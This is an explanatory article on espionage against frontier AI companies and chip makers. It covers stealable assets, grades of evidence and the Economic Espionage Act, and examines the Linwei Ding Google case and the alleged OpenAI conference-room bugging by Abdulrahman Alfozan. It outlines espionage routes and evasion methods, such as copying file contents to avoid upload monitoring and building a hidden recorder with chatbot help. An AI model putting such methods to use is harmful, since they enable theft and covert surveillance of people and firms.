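# Foreign espionage against frontier AI companies and chip firms, and whether a lab's plans could stay secret

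## What a rival state would want to know, and what counts as evidence

Espionage against AI companies and chip firms is the attempt by foreign governments, or people acting for their benefit, to obtain those firms' secrets. The few targets include developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and designers of the chips those systems run on, above all Nvidia. Since 2018, public court files, company statements, press reports and official warnings have described thefts, break-ins and recruitment attempts. Some of these cases involve a foreign state, while in others a state's involvement is only alleged.

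Most of that record concerns technology, but some strategists also worry about secret plans. Their concern starts with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as a state's ability to get the outcomes it prefers in every field of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Very advanced AI might give a state this advantage by producing new weapons, or cyberattacks that disable an opponent's means of retaliation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought it plausible that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". If so, a leading developer, or the government behind it, might use a short lead to act against rival projects before they caught up.

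Such a plan would depend on secrecy, because a rival that learned of it in time could attack the leader's project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), expect states in an AI race to consider sabotage and even missile strikes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says a state might even risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving at an explosive rate. It also gives reasons for doubt, including that destroying a rival's programme may not be feasible.

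It is disputed whether AI can deliver such an advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a system far ahead of today's might dominate today's systems but not a competitor only slightly behind it. Foreign governments could still have reason to spy because, as *Demonstrating Restraint* observes, they may fear for their countries' survival while the technical possibility remains deeply uncertain. Could a company keep its strategic intentions from a rival state?

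### Four things worth stealing

Strategic intentions are what a company's leaders plan to do and when, including which systems to build, what to release or hold back, what to agree with governments and how to use a lead over competitors. A spy might also want chip and data-centre designs, algorithmic secrets or model weights, and most of the public record is about these.

Chip makers and cloud companies hold designs in bulk, as drawings, specifications and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The files that Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took in 2022 and 2023 covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card and the coordinating software, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Prosecutors presented evidence on more than 2,000 pages of it. Nobody can memorise that much, so a thief has to copy the designs,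 and copying leaves traces. A stolen design stays valuable for as long as the hardware it describes is ahead of what the recipient can make, which is usually years.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models more effectively. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, locates them in code, documents, messages and the memories of researchers and executives. Some are very small, and participants in the study's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A secret stays useful for anywhere from weeks to years, depending on how soon something better replaces the method or a competitor discovers it independently. The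 potential gain is large, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But a stolen method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are files on servers, which a company can gather in one place and guard. Whoever has them can run the model at once without doing any research. Their value fades as newer models overtake the stolen one, whereas Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a good method can improve every model its new owner later trains.

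A company's strategic intentions are known to a handful of executives and board members and the officials they deal with, though assistants, lawyers and schedulers see parts of them too. People mostly discuss these plans aloud, but some details end up in slides, messages and calendar entries. In September 2026 OpenAI found a recorder hidden in an executive conference room. Prosecutors said meetings there often touched on the product roadmap, research and government engagement, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). Like the smallest algorithmic secrets, a plan may fit into one sentence, and a rival can use it without chips or engineers if it believes the plan is real. But leaders change their minds, so a plan stolen in March may mislead its reader in June. A spy therefore needs continuing access, which increases the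 risk of discovery each week.

### Existence, content and timing

A government can know only part of a plan. It may know that the plan exists, meaning that a company's leaders intend to use a lead in some decisive way. It may know the plan's content: which systems would be used, against whom, by what means, and with which officials' consent. It may also know the timing, either as a date or as the event that would trigger the plan.

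A rival state's options depend on what it knows about a project. If it knows only that the project exists, it can speed up its own programme, harden its networks or protest through diplomats. If it knows the project's content, it can protect or sabotage the thing that matters. It needs some idea of timing to pre-empt the project or to decide that it can still wait. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which states hold back dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage each other's, and says that world's stability depends on each side having "sufficient visibility" of the other. How much is sufficient depends on which of existence, content and timing a state must see before its threat is credible.

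A rival state could partly answer the existence question without a spy, because several American developers state openly that they aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. But aiming to build such systems is not the same as intending to use them against anyone, and a rival that inferred such an intention could not know whether it was right without a source inside the company.

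Timing looks harder to discover. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, describes how weather aircraft with specially designed paper filters collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test. Washington already knew that Moscow wanted a bomb, and it learned from the debris that Moscow had one, though some senior officials needed further intelligence before they believed it. The essay predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for AI. If a company's leaders plan to act once a system reaches some level of ability, the date also depends on research results that nobody can schedule, so a spy could not learn it because the company would not know it either.

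### Routes in

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to obtaining algorithmic secrets, in nine categories, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-ins. Six broad routes cover most of what is relevant to AI companies.

An insider, a person with authorised access who takes or passes on information, can reach whatever their job requires. Insiders may act for a state, a competitor or a company of their own, and the act of copying looks the same in each case. Network intrusion reaches anything on a connected machine, including weights, code, and the mail and calendars that show the outline of a plan. A hidden recording captures what people say but never write down. Listening devices may be all a spy needs to learn ideas or plans, but they are at most one step in a longer operation to steal model weights.

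Recruitment turns an employee into a source through money, blackmail or affection, or gets a source hired by the company. Elicitation draws out information in conversation, such as at a conference or over dinner, without the speaker noticing the purpose. Anyone with an account can also use a company's public products to study a model, and can train another model on its answers (distillation) without the owner's permission. This may copy some of the model's ability, but it reveals little about the board's decisions, because they are not in the model.

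The RAND study drew on twenty specialists, half of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025. They consistently ranked human sources as the top threat, and they rated some routes, including recruiting former employees and tricking staff, as feasible even for a lone amateur with a few days and $1,000. The specialists were judging what an attacker could do rather than counting past attacks, and their judgements concern methods rather than plans. Still, people can reveal either in conversation, so applying the findings to plans is only a small step. RAND grades defences on five security levels, and most of the measures it lists protect files and systems more readily than conversation.

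### The ladder of proof

People who make public claims of espionage have checked them to very different degrees. The table lists the kinds of claim from least to most tested.

| Kind of claim | Who stands behind it | What check it has passed |
|---|---|---|
| Press allegation | A reporter, often relying on unnamed sources | An editor's judgement |
| Leaked intelligence assessment | Analysts, by way of whoever leaked it | Internal review, with the underlying sources hidden |
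| Company disclosure | The firm, which holds the logs and chooses what to publish | The firm's own investigators and lawyers |
| Criminal complaint | An investigator under oath | A judge's finding of probable cause |
| Indictment | Prosecutors | A grand jury's finding of probable cause, normally without hearing the defence |
| Conviction | A jury or judge, or the defendant's own plea | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, or an admission |
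| Conviction upheld on appeal | Appeal judges | Review of the trial for legal error |

The order reflects how far evidence has been tested, so a leaked assessment may still be right and a conviction wrong. Attribution, the judgement that a particular state or group was behind an act, also often rests on weaker proof than the act itself. In the OpenAI recorder case, prosecutors have charged an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with trying to intercept conversations. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the complaint does not detail what he might have wanted to do with any recordings, so it supports no conclusion about a foreign government. Ding's case shows a similar division. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out his seven economic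 espionage convictions in August 2026 and let seven for trade-secret theft stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

Other China-related prosecutions have failed too. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an academic, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive the US space agency NASA about its research grants. Times Higher Education's headline, *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*, calls it a spying case, although the judge treated it as an alleged fraud. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, by the law firm Sidley, describes how the Justice Department gave up its prosecution of the Pangang Group companies, which are Chinese and state-owned, after years of argument over whether it had validly served them with a summons. It dropped the case with prejudice, so it can't bring the same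 charges again. The outcome illustrates how hard it is to try a state-owned firm, but it doesn't settle whether the accusation was true.

### Two offences in American law

Most of the court cases rest on the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two crimes, both requiring a trade secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), trade secrets can include financial and business information and plans as well as engineering, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A company's unpublished strategy could qualify.

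Trade-secret theft (section 1832 of the US criminal code) means stealing a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing or intending that the theft will harm the owner. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The crime does not require a foreign government's involvement, and the maximum sentence is ten years. Economic espionage (section 1831) carries up to fifteen years and requires prosecutors to show that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or its "instrumentality". The Justice Department's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four* extends that last term to firms that a foreign government substantially owns or controls. A private company in China does not qualify just because it is Chinese.

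In April 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria, ruling on a motion in Ding's case, held that Section 1831 can apply even if no foreign government sponsored the theft and the thief handed nothing over, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The thief did have to intend or know that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, not just China as a country, but Chhabria said the benefit could be reputational, strategic or tactical.

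A rival state would gain strategically from a stolen plan, which suits section 1831, but that section requires the most difficult proof, that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Section 1832 instead requires an intended economic benefit, which a thief of plans may not have had. Prosecutors may therefore choose another law. The charge against Alfozan, interception of oral communications, carries at most five years and falls under neither section, so a count of Economic Espionage Act prosecutions would miss the case of the recorder in OpenAI's conference room.

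Chip smuggling does not belong in a tally of espionage. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers in an alleged scheme involving 130 machines, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). If the charges are true, the defendants broke export controls by moving goods that Nvidia sells openly to permitted buyers, and the Chinese customers gained computing power but no secrets.

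### What the record leaves out

A theft enters the public record only if somebody notices it and somebody discloses it. Because of detection lag, the time between the first theft or intrusion and its discovery, the most recent period always looks quieter than it was. After discovery, a company may stay silent because publicity alarms customers and a trial can put the stolen secret at further risk. Intelligence services also have reason to stay silent, since disclosing what they know about a foreign operation may expose how they know it.

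The remaining evidence is weighted towards people who copied files on monitored systems and stayed within reach of arrest. Successful elicitation leaves no log entry and possibly no witness, because the person who talked does not know anything happened. The record also comes largely from American courts and companies, so it has far more on attempts to spy on American firms than on what American agencies have learned about Chinese ones.

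Some distortions make espionage look more common than it is. Prosecutors under pressure to find foreign spies may see them where there are none, as Hu's lawyer accused the FBI of doing, and a company may prefer to blame a leak on a foreign state rather than its own carelessness. So the number of proven thefts is a fair lower bound on all thefts, but the number of alleged state operations is not a lower bound on real ones. Theft of strategic intentions is mostly undercounted, because it need not involve taking a file, and few cases would reach court even if foreign services were doing it regularly.

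## The Google engineer convicted of taking AI chip and data-centre secrets

Linwei Ding copied confidential files out of Google's network for almost a year, and the company didn't find out until months after he had stopped. Courts have since examined his conduct in unusual detail. He was first indicted in March 2024, and appeals were still open in October 2026.

### An engineer with other employers

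Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres, including the part that lets graphics processors (GPUs) run machine learning efficiently. The job gave him authorised access to confidential material on the data centres' hardware, software and the AI models they supported.

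Ding began uploading confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022. He started looking for jobs in China the same month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). By 13 June he had an offer to become chief technology officer of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that planned to develop software for speeding up machine learning on GPUs. The offer was 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800) plus a bonus and shares. He spent five months in China from late October 2022 and joined Rongshu's investor meetings there. His contract with Google barred outside work in its line of business, and he never told Google about Rongshu.

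The main series of uploads ended on 2 May 2023. By the end of that month Ding was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He applied on its behalf to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, and in November he transferred seven per cent of Zhisuan to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital. A few days later he pitched the company to investors at an event in Beijing. The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial, describes the pitch as his attempt to become a successful entrepreneur. Ding then sent colleagues a document stating that Zhisuan only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform before adapting it to Chinese conditions.

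In December 2023 he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, a government scheme that pays experts abroad to bring their skills to China. In it he wrote that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level.

### What he took, and how much

The files described how Google builds AI supercomputers. Many covered its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for AI work, from their internal components to the machines that house them. Ding also took Google's designs for the machines that hold its GPUs, which it buys from another company, and for the system that links thousands of those GPUs. He took specifications for the SmartNIC too, a custom network card that takes over networking work from a server's main processor.

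The software documents may have mattered as much as the chip designs. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together on one task, and Google's software divides the work and moves data among them. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Google had spent ten years on that process. Reuters reports that Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its reliance on Nvidia.

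Published accounts differ on how much Ding took, mainly because they count different things at different stages of the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first indictment, gave the figure of 500 files that some newspapers still repeated in September 2026. The second indictment doubled that figure but covered the same account and dates, so the increase reflects a fuller count rather than more theft. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the government's later total and the number of documents at issue in the trial.

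| Stage | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| First indictment, March 2024 | More than 500 files | Confidential files in his personal account |
| Second indictment, February 2025 | More than 1,000 files | The same, after a fuller count |
| Government's total, reported May 2026 | 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything he uploaded in 2022–23 |
| Trial, January 2026 | 105 documents | Those that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
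| Announcement of the verdict, January 2026 | More than 2,000 pages | Confidential material containing trade secrets |

The 2,000 pages are probably the combined length of the 105 documents, since the whole collection was about 14,000 pages, but the Justice Department does not state this in its announcement.

### Nineteen months

Google logged its employees' file transfers, including transfers to personal cloud storage, and used software and human analysts to look for suspicious activity. Ding copied the contents of files into new documents on his work laptop and uploaded those instead of the originals, which prosecutors said helped him escape immediate detection. His job also gave him a legitimate reason to open much of what he copied.

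Google first caught Ding over a smaller incident, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator on 8 December that he had wanted the files as evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He then signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the thousand or more files from the previous year. The indictment contains no sign that Google searched his older activity at that point. Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and so after he signed the statement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

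Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024 and resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads. Camera footage showed that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days in December when he was in China, making it look as if he was at work. Google had a system that flagged employees whose badge scans and logins came from different locations, and it should have flagged Ding if he was logging in from China on those days. It is unclear from the indictment whether it did. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight, and arrested him in March.

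Google discovered the uploads just over 19 months after the first one and almost eight months after the main series ended. It had the relevant logs, but did not look for the uploads until it had reason to suspect Ding of more than he had admitted. That reason arose because he was seeking investors for his own company and had to appear in front of them. A source working for an intelligence service would need neither a company nor investors, and might have gone unnoticed for longer. The 19 months is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a company would catch a professional spy, and no guide to how quickly it would catch someone who listens and copies nothing.

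### Fourteen guilty verdicts and seven acquittals

The first indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. The second divided the stolen material into seven categories and charged him with both trade-secret theft and economic espionage for each. In January 2026, after an eleven-day trial in San Francisco, a jury took three hours to convict him on all fourteen counts.

Prosecutors argued that Ding wanted to earn more than his own knowledge could bring him. They said he had told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing technology, and that he had lied to Google about the files. To link him to the Chinese government, as the espionage counts required, they pointed to the talent-programme application and to his presentations, which cited Beijing's AI policies. They also offered evidence that he intended to help two entities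 controlled by the Chinese government with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that part of the information was already public in patents. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Google restricted the secrets to staff whose work involved them. The defence also said that prosecutors were asking the jury to speculate about Ding's purpose, since he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

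The jury rejected both arguments. Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft convictions stand in June 2026, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He left the espionage counts for a separate decision.

Chhabria's difficulty with those counts was the timing. They required Ding to have had the Chinese government's benefit in mind when he took the files, but the charged thefts ended in April 2023 and the evidence about Chinese state entities came from the following autumn. At a June hearing described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

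Prosecutors tried to close the gap in two ways. They argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived his plan to work with Chinese state entities as early as May 2022, since he later acted on it. Chhabria had already called a similar inference "too great a leap" in May 2026. They also argued that Ding committed the crime again in December 2023, when he moved the files from his cloud account to his own computer and his interest in state customers was already documented. But Chhabria doubted that a person could steal the same documents twice by moving them to a different device, and he said prosecutors had not presented this theory to the jury. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said they could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences.

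The indictment also describes new files that Ding uploaded from China on 2 December 2023, but none of the fourteen counts covers them. If prosecutors had been able to show that those files contained trade secrets, they could have argued about his intent at that time, for which they had better evidence.

On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He ruled that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The ruling did not rule out that Ding had such an intention later. The theft convictions stand, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

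At a hearing in April 2025, long before the trial, Chhabria said he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. When he refused to dismiss the espionage charges, Courthouse News reported, he relied on a Zhisuan memo about marketing the company to public universities and municipal governments. He still thought it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself. The indictment dates what appears to be the same memo to 14 December 2023, eight months after the last charged theft. The memo was enough to get the charges to trial, where prosecutors had to prove what Ding intended at the time of the thefts.

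### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that the proper range was zero to six months, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria went above that range and sentenced Ding to a day under twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also fined Ding $25,000 and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution.

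In the August order, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the later hearing, he described a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint. The descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the first referred to Ding's plans for the material and the second to his copying.

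The State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies on 19 October 2026, accusing one of them, Zhisuan, of knowingly engaging in or benefiting from significant theft of American trade secrets. The other four belong to or have ties to MiraclePlus, an incubator that Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) describes as an investor in Zhisuan. UDN's *美制裁中國籍前Google工程師相關公司 北京促撤回措施* does not list Rongshu, the company that had offered Ding a job in 2022, among those sanctioned. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions, threatened unspecified "necessary measures" and denied that China's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets.

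Both sides have appealed. Ding is contesting his theft convictions, while the Justice Department wants the espionage convictions back.

### The link to the Chinese state

After the verdict Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI assistant director, said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government" and called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. That conviction no longer stands. The charges had never alleged that Ding acted for China's government, since section 1831 does not require a government sponsor.

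Prosecutors linked the theft to the Chinese government only through Ding's own actions. He quoted government policy to investors, applied for government money, and hoped to sell services to government bodies. Prosecutors did not charge that a Chinese official had asked him to take anything or paid him for it. A government that rewards people for bringing expertise home may not need to direct them, so the absence of instructions does not rule out a benefit to the state. But a founder with no stolen files might have quoted the same policies and applied to the same programme, so the evidence only weakly supports the claim that Beijing was behind the theft.

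The sanctions add little on this point. The State Department did not have to prove its case to a jury. Its statement, as reported by UDN, said Ding had sought to benefit himself and Chinese technology companies, and did not name the Chinese government as the beneficiary.

It is also unclear whether anyone in China received the documents. Ding knew Google's systems and told investors that he could reproduce them, but his lawyers maintained that he gave the files to nobody. The theft convictions did not require proof that he had passed them on. His lawyers also said that Zhisuan was defunct by the time of the sentencing. The case is therefore strong evidence that one engineer can take a large body of technical files from a company with extensive monitoring, but much weaker evidence that a rival gained from them.

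### What Ding could have learned about Google's plans

None of the seven categories of trade secret covers the strategic intentions of Google's leaders. Prosecutors chose the categories to fit a trade-secret case, so the other 1,150 documents may reveal more about those intentions. Still, the government consistently described the theft as one of infrastructure, which is what Ding wanted to build.

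Technical designs can reveal some intentions, however. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the files described the architecture of Google's fourth- and sixth-generation TPUs. Google announced the sixth generation in May 2024, a year after Ding's main uploads ended, so anyone who read those files in 2023 would have known roughly what Google meant to build next before its customers did. This is a strategic intention only in a narrow sense, but it is fairly dependable because a company can't easily redesign a chip late in its development. A rival could use the designs to estimate how much computing power Google might have in a year or two, but not to predict what Google's leaders would do with it.

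An engineer on the same systems might also be able to infer when a major training run had begun. The software that manages Google's data centres assigns tasks to the chips, so someone who could see its live records might notice one project taking over an unusually large share of them. The charges concern design documents and include no allegation that Ding copied job records or schedules. Even if he had seen them, he would have learned that Google was training something large, and perhaps when, but not whether its leaders intended to sell the result, keep it secret or use it against someone.

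If the defence's figure is right, Google stored some of its most valuable engineering knowledge where 160,000 people could read it, because many people needed it to do their jobs. Leaders planning a decisive use of AI would have no similar reason to share their plan, so an engineer in Ding's position would probably never see it written down.

He might see its effects, though. A plan that required a separate cluster, a large reservation of chips or a new restriction on who could use a model would need engineers to carry it out, and they would know something unusual was under way even if nobody told them why. How early a spy in an engineering team could detect a secret plan would therefore depend partly on how much technical preparation it needed and how far in advance.

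## The recording device in OpenAI's executive conference room

Ding's files would have revealed little about what Google's leaders planned to do. Prosecutors in San Francisco accuse another engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, of seeking that kind of information by hiding a recorder in a room where OpenAI's executives met. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence. Almost everything the public knows about that evidence comes from prosecutors' filings, press accounts of those filings and OpenAI's statements.

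### From the first questions to the arrest

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025 as an engineer on the team behind ChatGPT. He had been a permanent U.S. resident since 2020 and had applied for citizenship. OpenAI paid him $385,000 a year and granted him $2.2 million in equity when he started, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

Prosecutors allege that from 17 August to 16 September 2026 he used AI tools to ask about OpenAI's meeting rooms and when they were free. He asked where outside partners usually met OpenAI's staff and requested a list of that day's meetings in one room, according to the Israeli site Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. In September, prosecutors say, he also used his wife's AI chatbot account to learn how to build a recorder and encrypt what it stored.

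OpenAI's staff found a recorder on 30 September and concluded that someone had installed it on or about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The room had no security camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan nearby on several days. Israeli outlets differ on the number of sightings. Kikar HaShabbat reports eight in September, while ynet's *סערה ב-OpenAI* reports about twelve in a month. They may be counting different periods.

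OpenAI then put a camera in the room. On 5 October the camera filmed Alfozan coming in and looking behind the television. That day he also left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found a second, similar recorder along with his wallet and identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it came from, and had identified the employee before handing the matter to the FBI. It called the recorder sophisticated and said it had evidence that he planned to place more around the building. The company also said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, or taken any out of its systems. That was an interim finding by the company's own investigators, and it did not cover conversations.

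### One charge and two bail rulings

A grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October on a single count of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The indictment covers about 28 September to 5 October, according to the Chinese-language American newspaper 世界新聞網's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a $250,000 fine and three years of supervised release. Because the offence includes trying to use a device, prosecutors may not have to prove that the recorder captured a conversation.

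Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Magistrate Judge Alex Tse had denied his first request for bail on 19 October, ruling that there was a significant risk he would not appear in court. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay the full amount of any bond the court set, and Tse asked whether Alfozan would then be "risking anything" himself, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

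The trial judge is Vince Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's case. On 17 November he set the trial for 20 January 2027 and said he was worried the defence was not getting all the evidence it should (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). He also doubted whether Alfozan should stay in jail without evidence to support a more serious charge, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

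That same week, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for another government. On 24 November Tse granted bail. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. He set bond at $1 million. Alfozan had to pay half, and three friends guaranteed the rest. Alfozan must wear a GPS ankle monitor, keep a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. His lawyers plan to ask for a later trial date.

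Tse's remark describes the prosecution's position on espionage in late November, after investigators had spent more than six weeks examining Alfozan's devices. Tse was deciding whether the charge justified detention, so his remark has no bearing on whether Alfozan hid the recorder.

### Why prosecutors describe the room in such detail

According to the complaint, people in the room frequently discussed OpenAI's research, product plans and business opportunities. They also discussed its "strategic decisions, capabilities, priorities, government engagements, and commercial relationships". A spy trying to learn the company's strategic intentions would want to hear about these subjects.

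The interception charge does not depend on the subject of the conversations. The indictment refers to conversations about OpenAI's business operations, which would include a budget meeting as well as a discussion of superintelligence. Prosecutors stressed the subject because they wanted to keep Alfozan in jail and were arguing that his conduct could endanger national security. They told the court that OpenAI executives had met government officials in the conference room in the days around the device's installation. A recording of such a meeting would expose the officials' positions as well as the company's.

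The description would also allow a later charge of trade-secret theft, but prosecutors would have to show that the conversations he recorded contained trade secrets.

Senior officials went further than the complaint, in which investigators had not established why Alfozan wanted the recordings or whether he meant to give them to anyone. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said Alfozan had allegedly tried to capture communications about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, connected the arrest to a global race.

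### Recordings older than the device

Prosecutors filed a fuller account on 23 November, the day before the second bail ruling. They had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, and prosecutor Nick Parker told the court the next day that there were 540. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September 2026. *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 that relays the Financial Times, puts the recordings at more than 160 hours. At least one captured a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government, which Antena 3 does not name and which may not have been Saudi Arabia's.

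Alfozan allegedly kept AI-generated transcripts too. He sorted the recordings by date, renamed them based on what people said and uploaded some to Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. His phone held photographs of a confidential document containing the terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

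These dates seem to conflict with the complaint. A recorder installed on 28 September and found on 30 September could have run for 72 hours at most, yet prosecutors describe more than 160 hours of recordings from dozens of meetings over three weeks. Most likely, he placed that particular recorder on 28 September but had already been recording by some means for weeks.

Other evidence supports this. He had allegedly been asking about rooms since August, and cameras repeatedly filmed him near this one in September. He owned a second recorder, and his phone contained photographs of another concealed recorder and of electronic equipment in other meeting rooms. Prosecutors also found notes suggesting that he planned to collect his devices before leaving the company. The recorder that OpenAI found still held its memory card, so the files on his computer probably came from earlier recordings. That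 recorder might instead have transmitted them, since some of the chatbot questions were about listening remotely.

Some of the files may not have come from a hidden device. Alfozan could have recorded some meetings openly or on his own phone, and prosecutors say only that he recorded "numerous" meetings that he neither attended nor had any right to attend. Antena 3 attributes the 160 hours to the device in the conference room. But only dozens of the 540 files contain OpenAI meetings, so the total may include long recordings of an empty room or recordings unrelated to the company.

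Most of the three weeks falls before the period in the indictment, so unless prosecutors widen the charge, the jury will rule only on a few days at the end of September and the start of October. Prosecutors could still try to use the earlier recordings as evidence of his intent.

### The alleged Saudi contacts

Prosecutors say Alfozan took a close interest in OpenAI's business with Saudi Arabia. He repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool that staff use for work, about the company's meetings with Humain, an AI firm backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and with the Saudi communications ministry. He looked up a visit that ministry officials made to OpenAI's offices on 9 September, and afterwards asked for details of the meeting, including internal messages about it. Investigators also reported that he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs", according to UA.News' *US court keeps former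 OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

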